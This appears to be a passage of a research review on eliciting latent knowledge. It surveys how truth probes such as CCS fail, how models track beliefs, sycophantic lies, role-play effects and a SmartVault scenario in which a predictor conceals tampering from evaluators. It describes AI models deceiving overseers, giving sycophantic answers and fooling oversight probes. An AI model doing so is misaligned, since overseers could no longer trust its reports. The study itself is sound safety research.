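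Commercial models failed in the opposite direction. On a multiple-choice version of the tests, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on personal beliefs but only 49% on attributed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55% on attributed beliefs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69%. These models kept to the facts but often failed to report what James believed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did not have this problem with the cups, perhaps because they had learned nothing in training about the colour of Anna's cup.

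### From the cup to the vault

Small changes in wording can affect how models treat beliefs. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) gave ten models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked whether the user believed X. The correct answer was yes whether or not X was true. With some verbs, the models' average accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, and with others it was 14 points lower. The belief router worked with three verbs in one model, which is limited evidence that a detector based on it would handle ordinary language.

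Uncertain beliefs are a further difficulty. Steele and colleagues found that when a text said someone *might* believe the cup was blue, even capable models tended to answer with the real colour. An evaluator watching ambiguous footage will often hold a similarly uncertain belief.

The narrator of the cup stories also states what is real, as in "In reality, the cup is red," so the reality router may select whatever the narrator asserts. The SmartVault's predictor instead has to infer the theft from the actions and the footage, and none of the cup experiments shows that the same router would select a fact the model had inferred.

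## Do truth probes find the truth or somebody's opinion?

A truth probe classifies statements as true or false from a model's activations, but it can track somebody's opinion instead. Researchers have caused this by adding one character's view to a prompt. Probes trained on correct labels are less susceptible to this, but they can also fail when the task gets harder or the context changes. Almost all the experiments use questions that people can answer, so they are weak evidence about the questions people can't answer, which matter most for ELK.

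Truth probes are the simplest reporters researchers have built, with the language model as the predictor. A probe is a direct translator if it reads a direction that encodes what the model treats as true, and a human simulator if it reads one that encodes what people would say. A linear probe is too small to simulate anyone by itself, so it can only be a human simulator by reusing what the model has already computed about people.

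### Using logic instead of labels

People usually label the examples used to train a probe, so the probe can learn their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS takes a yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and makes two texts from it. One text, x⁺, answers "Yes" and the other, x⁻, answers "No". The model processes both, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply learn which word came last. They then train a linear probe p, which gives the probability that a text is true, to minimise the average over all questions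 of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises a probe that gives both texts probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. The truth of a text changes when the answer changes, but other features, such as whether the text mentions cats, can stay the same. A probe that detects mentions of cats would output 1 for both texts in a pair that mentions them, giving a loss of 2.

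CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers used the test labels to choose whichever reading scored higher. No CCS probe could therefore score below 50%.

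The researchers also tried starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This misled one model, UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The CCS probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was not just repeating the model's output. It could still have been detecting what people would say, because people know the answers to these questions.

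### Coherent opinions also have a low loss

Anyone with coherent opinions who thinks a statement is true also thinks its negation is false. Their opinions therefore satisfy the same conditions as the truth.

In the SmartVault example, the human who sees the frozen camera's footage is about 99.9% sure the diamond is there, while the predictor gives it a 2% chance. In both cases the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, so the first term of the CCS loss is zero. The second term is about 0.000001 for the human's belief and 0.0004 for the predictor's. CCS would slightly favour the human's mistaken belief, because the human is more confident.

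Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, and consider a probe with

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero whether h gives the correct answers, a conspiracy theorist's answers or random ones.

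They also proved that any existing probe has a counterpart with the same loss for every other possible set of answers. If we replace both of a question's probabilities with one minus their value, the answer reverses but the loss stays the same. (This requires a symmetric version of the loss, which Farquhar and colleagues used in their experiments.)

These theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent every rule, or that training would find a particular one. Which rule training finds depends on inductive bias, as does the choice between the two reporters when every label is correct. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

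### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Most of these experiments used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the simplest one, the probe had to learn to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, but the researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

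A more realistic version added a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it gave her opinion of whether the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similar pattern, but the result was clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

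The probes may not have been tracking what Alice believes. Both texts in a pair contain the same opinion from Alice, so the opinion alone can't satisfy the CCS loss. The texts differ in whether the final label agrees with her. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

Another experiment makes word matching a less likely explanation. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering several examples. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not give her answer to the final example. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, while the others predicted the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, and they generally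 did well on other topics.

This result has another possible explanation. The prompt makes Alice's answer the likely next text, so the probe might be detecting the model's prediction of that text rather than a separate representation of her opinion. Either would be a problem for ELK, because the probe would give wrong answers whenever Alice is wrong.

Two simpler methods that don't use a consistency condition were less affected by Alice's dislike of companies, but they followed the added words and her stated opinions much as CCS did. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the activations vary most. PCA and CCS gave the same answers more often than their accuracies would predict. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent, and that its consistency condition contributes little. A probe trained on correct labels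 worked well in all their experiments.

### Could researchers list every truth-like feature?

In 2022, Collin Burns anticipated that CCS might find what a human would say, but argued that this need not make the method fail, because a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth. The models of the time might represent little more than what people would say is true. A future model with superhuman knowledge would also represent its own beliefs about what is true, since these would help it predict accurate text. But it would have little reason to work out whether, say, Bill Gates would agree with each statement, unless the prompt required it.

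Researchers could then search for these features one at a time, each uncorrelated with those already found. To identify the model's own view, they could use questions that are too hard for people. On such questions, the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give one far from 50%. Burns expected that one to three bits of information would be enough to choose between the candidates, meaning there would be at most eight, and thought that even 1,024 candidates would probably not make much difference.

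The list may be much longer. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model of internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Their experiments don't settle this, because the prompts mentioned Alice, and Burns had allowed for that exception. But the SmartVault's predictor has to predict what guards and robbers will do, so their beliefs would often matter even if nobody asked about them.

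Combinations of features could make the list even longer. Suppose a model stores its answers on 20 topics along 20 separate directions. Reversing the answers on any combination of topics gives another consistent set of opinions, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets. Labels can rule out sets that are wrong about topics people understand, but not sets that are wrong only about other topics.

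Experiments on a more recent model, Llama-3.3-70B, also suggest that truth isn't confined to one direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes training a probe on many kinds of true and false statements, removing the direction it used, and training another on what was left. The first five directions were at right angles to each other, yet each classified every kind of statement well. They may be copies of the same information, so they don't prove that the model holds five different views of what is true. But they would make it harder to know when a search had found every view.

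Searching for uncorrelated features could also miss the truth. If people are right about 95% of a balanced set of questions, their answers have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, so a search that found the human's answers first would then skip the correct ones. Repeated searches might do better. In the experiment with companies, CCS found Alice's answers from some starting weights and the correct answers from others. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion outright, however, CCS consistently found her opinion.

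High accuracy also does not show that the model's own view is on the list, because a feature that represents what people would say would pass the same tests. Burns acknowledged that the 2022 experiments did not try to distinguish the two.

The proposed way to tell the two views apart works only when people know that they don't know the answer. They may recognize this about an unsolved problem in mathematics, but the human watching the vault's frozen camera is 99.9% confident. Both features would give confident answers about the vault, and the test wouldn't show which one was the human's.

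### Models that make mistakes for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests whether probes can recover the truth from a model that gives wrong answers. The researchers trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it named Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 31 = 56 and accepts 25 + 31 = 66. The researchers made 96 such models by training each of eight language models separately on 12 datasets.

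"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes on prompts that named Alice and tested them on prompts that named Bob. In Alice's prompts, the training labels match both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give. These two answers differ in Bob's prompts, so the test shows which one the probe learned.

The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They also calculated the performance gap recovered, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, with a floor based on Bob's answers and a ceiling based on correct ones. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap when transferred from Alice's prompts to Bob's.

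In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On average, the best probe scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The table shows how much of the gap between floor and ceiling several methods recovered. A contrast pair is a pair of texts with opposite answers, as in CCS.

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
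|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75% | not tested |
| Difference between average true and false activations, on contrast pairs | 72% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

The last column shows that adding questions nobody can label made CCS much worse, even though its main attraction was that it could learn from such questions. CCS and PCA may be best used on reliable examples, where truth is easier to find. But when they did well on Alice's easy questions, they rarely switched to Bob's answers later. Probes trained on labels were less predictable in this respect.

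Probes in the middle layers mostly kept giving correct answers when the prompt named Bob, but some in the later layers switched to the answer the model was about to give. Early layers had little useful information. Mallen and colleagues therefore picked the earliest layer at which a probe got at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing. Trainers could apply this rule without examples of Bob's mistakes, even if they didn't know when a model would err.

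Prompt wording also mattered. With Mistral-7B, using a variety of prompt formats reduced the average recovery from 63% to 41%, and CCS fell from 67% to slightly below zero. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct brought the average back to 61%.

The researchers also tried to detect unreliable answers without labelled examples of them. They recorded each layer's probe output on Alice's easy questions, then flagged later questions whose outputs formed an unusual pattern. The method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95 on average. It worked less well on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so it probably wasn't just detecting his name.

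### A probe for Alice's opinion would also pass

These experiments are good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one, but they are a weaker test of whether a probe is a direct translator.

Alice is always right, even on the hard questions, so a probe that had learned to report what Alice would say would pass the test. It would still give her correct answer when the prompt names Bob. The experiment therefore rules out a probe that repeats the model's output, but not one that simulates the person whose answers supplied its labels. In ELK, the labels come from people who are right about easy cases and wrong about some hard ones. An experiment closer to ELK would make Alice wrong about some of the hard questions too.

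The probe was also trained on correct labels for the same kind of problem it would face later. Easy and hard additions differ mainly in the size of the numbers. Footage of a visible theft and footage from a frozen camera may differ much more, and nobody can supply correct labels for the frozen footage.

Bob's mistakes are also artificial. The researchers trained them into a finished model with a small adjustment to its weights, and in most datasets a mistake follows a simple rule, such as checking one digit. Bob isn't missing any evidence, and the model doesn't have to work out what he has seen. The researchers also trained the model directly to give the correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have made those answers easier to find. A real predictor would have learned about people throughout its training, perhaps with one value slot for both beliefs and facts, and might never have needed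 to put its knowledge of the vault into words.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Truth probes generalize less reliably from easy to hard questions when the hard questions need extra steps. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", negated versions of these, statements that count cities in a country, and sums with one to three operations. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

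From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on the simple statements was almost perfect on other simple statements. But between layers 4 and 10, it got the negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The direction it found at these layers depended heavily on whether the sentence contained "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both simple and negated statements. This supports Mallen and colleagues' preference for middle layers, but also shows that high accuracy on the training task isn't enough to identify a good layer.

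No single layer was best for every task. The truth of simple facts became easy to read in the early to middle layers, but the truth of sums and of statements that required counting more than two cities became easy to read only later.

Probes for simple facts did poorly on these counting statements. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on statements about five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So the activations contained the answer, but training on the easier task did not produce a probe that could reliably extract it. This is close to the situation in ELK, where trainers can label cases like the two-city statements but not cases like the five-city ones.

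Training and task design may explain why this result differs from the 75% recovery in the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues had trained their models to judge both easy and hard examples of each task, whereas Poulis and colleagues used models without such training and made tasks harder by adding steps. The longer statements may have caused some of the difficulty. Poulis and colleagues also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models might represent the answers more uniformly.

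Asking the model to judge a statement also changed the truth direction. When the prompt began by asking whether the following was correct, the direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Such instructions could also help a probe transfer. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly without them, but with them it averaged 0.96 on simple, negated and combined facts. For ELK, trainers would need to know that the wording they used on questions they could check still produced the same direction on questions they couldn't.

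### Truth directions depend on what came before

Earlier sentences can move a probe's answer even when they are irrelevant. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in water, followed by a conclusion, such as that the children are wet. They compared the effect of an unrelated premise with the effect of the relevant one:

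error = |p(conclusion after an unrelated premise) − p(conclusion alone)| / |p(conclusion after the relevant premise) − p(conclusion alone)|

A good probe would score near 0, meaning that an unrelated sentence barely changes its output. For Llama-2-7B, probes trained without premises often scored close to 1, so an unrelated sentence changed their output about as much as a relevant one. Replacing the premise with random characters had a similar effect. Training with relevant premises reduced both scores to between about 0.4 and 0.8.

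They also compared two versions of OLMo-7B. In the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions, the probe depended more on whether the text had called the premise correct or incorrect, and less on the model's own assessment of the premise. This suggests that instruction training makes models more likely to represent earlier claims as true. If the same happens in a reporter, an evaluator's remark that the diamond looks safe could change the reading of the probe meant to check that remark.

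Longer conversations can reverse the direction altogether. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on general factual questions in Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that told the model it was "opposite day", so that the probe would not simply learn which answer the model was expected to give. For each question, they measured

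margin = probe's score for the correct answer − probe's score for the wrong answer

and added up the results. The total is positive when the probe generally puts the correct answers on the "true" side.

The researchers then inserted a conversation in which the model had supposedly talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about chakras. The same thing happened with questions about the model's consciousness after a conversation on that subject. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes.

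Stories had a much weaker effect, so the topic alone doesn't explain the reversal. The effect was stronger in the 27B model than in the 12B model, and the 4B model showed little change. CCS usually did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic. The study used only a few conversations, most of them unusual. Still, a trainer who checked a probe on general questions in the middle of such a conversation would have found nothing wrong.

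### When the user has already given an answer

Testing truth probes on sycophancy comes closer to the human-simulator problem, because a sycophantic model gives an answer that a particular person already believes. Ying and colleagues first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions without any opinion in the prompt, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted it as a sycophantic lie when the model switched from its original answer to the user's. They compared each lie with a case in which the same user gave a different answer and the model kept its own.

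Probes trained on any one of five other kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They could classify statements such as "Frodo carried the Ring" and "a triangle has three sides", but could barely detect when the model was giving in to the user.

The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies here because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked the facts should score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations should score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, which fits neither prediction.

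Yet a probe trained on all the kinds of examples together did well on each kind. So a direction that covers sycophancy exists, but ordinary facts aren't enough to find it. Ying and colleagues could also use the angle between two probes' directions to predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer, once they gave more weight to the directions in which the activations vary (R² = 0.98). But this calculation requires a probe already trained on labeled examples of the new kind.

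Part of the separation comes from training the model as an assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8B model, the score fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.59 in the chat version. Trainers might therefore find a general truth direction more easily before they train a model as an assistant, though even 0.74 is too low to rely on.

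Ying and colleagues could label sycophantic lies because they could remove the user's opinion and ask the model again. This method doesn't require the trainers to know the correct answer, so it could provide labels for questions that people get wrong, as long as the mistaken belief comes from something the trainers can delete. In the SmartVault, the evaluator's mistake comes from the footage and the plan, which are the predictor's own inputs. Deleting them would remove the evidence of tampering along with the mistake.

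## Does the model have a belief of its own to report?

A direct translator is possible only if the predictor has some view of the world that a reporter could put into words. Capable language models often behave as if they had such a view, and it mostly persists when they briefly play a character. But no internal state found so far clearly counts as the model's belief on every subject and in every context. Experiments also can't yet distinguish a model's own view from what well-informed people think.

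### Reality in a story and reality in the world

In a hypothetical story, the narrator, Vera, says she never touched the town's telescope, then complains a few lines later about how heavy it was to carry home. The story's stated reality is that Vera left the telescope alone, but a reader who judges each statement by everything that happens in the story would conclude that she took it. A language model could represent both versions without holding any view about the actual world, where neither Vera nor the telescope exists.

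If Vera also mentions that the Moon is made of glass, the model's view of the actual world matters too, because the all-seeing reader accepts the glass Moon as a fact of the story while the model presumably still represents the real Moon as rock. The oracle's labels in the barista stories, like the all-seeing reader's judgments, are about what is true in the story rather than in the actual world.

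### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal". A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it, or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to recover a system's attitudes as well as its concepts. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal. The value slot in the cup stories likewise holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

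Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal, in which a system lists an AI's most important attitudes as they change. Each entry could follow a format from the philosopher David Lewis that records the subject, the attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence expressing the proposition. A complete log would contain what a direct translator needs. It would also face ontology mismatch, and Chalmers accepts that some propositions may need new notation because no human sentence expresses them.

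Some methods recover whole propositions. Chalmers describes how Feng and colleagues (2024) combined probes for names and countries with a probe for binding, which let them list propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without training a separate probe for each one. However, such a list only captures what a text describes and does not show whether the model believes it.

People disagree about whether AI systems have minds, and so about whether they can believe anything. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. Generalized attitudes are enough for ELK, because a reporter can be right or wrong about what a predictor represents even if the predictor has no mind.

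### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before researchers treat it as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it stays consistent when someone negates, rephrases or combines statements.
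- **Uniformity:** one method of decoding it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces text.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. To illustrate the use condition, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

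The conditions concern what the model itself takes to be true, but they can also apply to beliefs it attributes to a character if accuracy is redefined as matching what the character would believe. This change is needed because a good representation of Noor's false belief is wrong about the milk. The table applies the conditions to the experiments in earlier sections.

| Condition | Truth directions | States that encode a character's belief |
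|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | nearly perfect on simple facts | about 80% in mid-sized models |
| Coherence | can reverse when a sentence contains "not", though less so in middle layers | drops after irrelevant changes in wording |
| Uniformity | poor transfer to harder questions and to sycophantic lies | subspaces differ between two sets of stories |
| Use | less direct evidence | swaps and removals change answers about the character |

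Truth directions do better than attributed beliefs on accuracy but worse on use. However, most of the interventions on attributed beliefs changed only the model's statements about a character. The evidence of use would be stronger if they also changed the model's prediction of what the character does next.

If a state met all four conditions for attributed beliefs, the model would also have beliefs of its own, at least about people. "Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk" is itself a proposition that the model can be right or wrong about.

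A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Penguins can fly". When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though some of the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. More varied training data might fix this failure. But trainers can label only settled questions, and for those questions, "true" coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists".

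For ELK, uniformity therefore matters most. If one decoding method worked on every subject that people can check, we would have some reason to trust it on subjects they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity, but they note that whether a representation looks uniform depends on the available tools. If a theory could predict which layer holds the verdict on each kind of statement, a representation that looks scattered today might prove uniform.

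### Whose beliefs are they?

A sceptic might say that a language model plays characters and has no settled view behind them, or, more bluntly, that it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the second objection confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for finding the truth, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so is useful.

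The objection about characters is harder to answer. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the view that language models are simulators whose characters are fleeting. The paper itself argues that some characters are stable "personas" with broadly coherent beliefs, and that training a model as an assistant makes one of them privileged. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and defends realism about characters, partly because attributing mental states to them is an efficient way to predict conversations. On either account, a reporter that accurately describes the assistant's beliefs may still be describing a character, and one trained to give answers that human evaluators like.

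The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found after role-played conversations support the sceptic. Gemma 3 27B answered 77.8% of questions about chakras correctly with no prior conversation, but none after a conversation in which it had supposedly praised the power of chakras. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Steering the model along a fixed direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so the model may not use a state in the same way when the context changes.

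Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but may have beliefs relative to a context. A direct translator would then have to report what the model takes to be true in this conversation, which may differ from what it takes to be true in another.

### Why belief is hard to attribute

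Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a practical version of this problem. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples in which they know what the model believes. They would need the same kind of examples to test a reporter.

Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict the system's behaviour. We usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions and desires. If a hungry dog goes to a cupboard, it probably expects to find food there. We are uncertain about a language model's desires as well as its beliefs. A model that only chats also takes no actions apart from writing, so when it contradicts itself, we can't look at its other actions to see which statement it believed.

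Prompts also complicate the question, because a prompt can change a model's beliefs or lead it to play a role. In one test, the prompt described Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asked about a possible breach. The model replied that everything was secure, but it described its posture and facial expression as if writing fiction. After prompts of this kind, telling the model to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always made it identify as Gemini again.

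When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt seems to have changed the model's belief about itself. This interpretation is reasonable, but persistence alone doesn't show whether the model sincerely believed it was Qwen or was committed to playing a role.

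Smith and colleagues also point out that a pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any component that represents them, because it finds each one separately by searching through possible moves. If a predictor's apparent beliefs arose in this way, an observer could attribute them to it based on its behaviour, but a reporter would have no internal state to read them from.

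### One number behind sixteen answers

Behaviour can still show whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average outcome. For each case, they answered 16 separate questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

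Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief in each case. For a yes-or-no decision j, they fitted

ln[p / (1 − p)] = αⱼ + βⱼ × ln[z / (1 − z)]

where p is the probability of a yes, and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for that decision. With βⱼ above zero, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. If the model's answers had little to do with one another, no value of z could predict them well.

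For the most capable models, a z inferred from some answers predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently.

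The belief also depended on the reasoning the model had just written. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, differences in that reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in their stated probabilities. Some of what a direct translator reports would therefore be specific to a single run of the model.

These results count against the claim that capable models have no coherent view, but they don't show whose view the answers express. A human simulator could pass this test. If a model always gave a typical doctor's answers, they could be just as coherent, and z would then measure the doctor's belief.

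### Darwin and the ether

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model's internal view changes when it plays someone with different beliefs. Their 15 characters included Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each, they compared 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

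The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. In a separate test, they inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

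Some versions of the model played a character set by a prompt or a list of biographical facts. Others were trained on 300 answers in the character's voice, or went through character training, a longer process that also used a written description of the character's worldview. For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment, a broad shift towards harmful behaviour after narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice. These models' false claims were mostly about other subjects, such as historical atrocities, which they denied, so the last row of the table isn't directly comparable with the others.

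| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.20 relative to the comparison falsehoods | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 for claims about historical evils | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character answers, the model identified as the character in 98% of its answers, but it usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often while still speaking in character. Prompting produced the character in every answer, but it didn't raise the probe's truth scores for the character's false beliefs into the range of true statements either. The role-play did lower the scores of these falsehoods less than those of the comparison falsehoods. The direction that separated the two kinds of falsehood was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth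 direction, so what the character would endorse seems largely separate from what the probe classifies as true.

Character training had a deeper effect. It made the model deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did, and it lowered the truth scores of modern facts that the character's era would have rejected. The truth direction also moved a long way, and the lower scores showed up only when the researchers retrained the probe.

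Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. They trained it on simple facts, whereas the characters' false beliefs were chosen to sound plausible. Two results give some support to this worry. After the model was trained on in-character answers, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, only 0.05 more than before. This implies a starting score of about 0.38, already well above that of typical false statements. A claim's score also predicted only weakly whether the model would defend it (r = 0.21).

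Another concern was that the probe was trained on plain text, but the researchers used it on chats. On chats, it still ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time at layer 56 of Llama, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The failure at those layers casts doubt on a second figure for character training, a rise of 0.124 at layer 30. The paper also describes that figure in one place as a simple rise and in another as a difference from the comparison falsehoods.

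The experiment is good evidence that playing Darwin doesn't make a model adopt Darwin's view of light. But the probe's labels follow the modern consensus, so the probe can't distinguish the model's own view from what a modern scientist would say. In ELK, the evaluator is much more like the modern scientist than like Darwin.

### If the model has no settled view, and if it has one

If the sceptic is right, a direct translator has no single answer when the model's characters disagree. Every reporter would simulate someone, and trainers could only choose whom it simulates. The human evaluator would still be a poor choice, because the human doesn't know about the frozen camera. Trainers would want the reporter to simulate the best-informed character available, much as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* asks for the judgment of an ideal evaluator.

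This conclusion is more convincing for opinions about chakras than for the vault. A predictor that correctly forecasts footage from a tampered camera has to account for the tampering, whatever character it is playing. Its information about the tampering could count as a generalized attitude in Chalmers' sense, and a reporter could be right or wrong about it. The sceptic would have to show that this information is as scattered as the chess program's attacks, with no state for a reporter to read, to rule out a direct translator here.

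If the sceptic is wrong, the two reporters differ in whose view they report, even if nobody can yet tell them apart. A reporter then has to pick out the model's own view from the many views the model represents. Training could also change the model's own view. For example, training a predictor on its evaluators' answers could shift its picture of the vault towards theirs, as character training shifted Llama's picture of the world towards the characters'. A direct translator that reported the predictor's view accurately would then repeat any mistakes the predictor had learned from its evaluators.

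## Which experiment could tell the two reporters apart?

An experiment could tell the two reporters apart by making the facts and the human's belief disagree, then checking which one the reporter's answer matches. Testers could stage the disagreement in the vault, or create it inside the predictor by changing its record of the facts or of the belief. No published study seems to have run the internal version in full, but researchers have tried several parts of it.

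### Four versions of the vault

Suppose the human always trusts the camera. The diamond may be present or stolen, and the camera may show a diamond or an empty pedestal. When someone asks whether the diamond is there, the two reporters answer as follows:

| | Camera shows a diamond | Camera shows an empty pedestal |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | translator yes, simulator yes | translator yes, simulator no |
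| Diamond stolen | translator no, simulator yes | translator no, simulator no |

The direct translator's answer depends only on the row, and the human simulator's depends only on the column. The easy training cases are the top left and bottom right cells, where the camera works and the reporters agree.

In its account of the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center compared only the two cases in which the camera shows a diamond. A reporter could get both right by saying the diamond is missing whenever it detects tampering. That reporter would be wrong about a vault that protects its diamond by showing thieves a recording of an empty pedestal, so a good test includes that case too.

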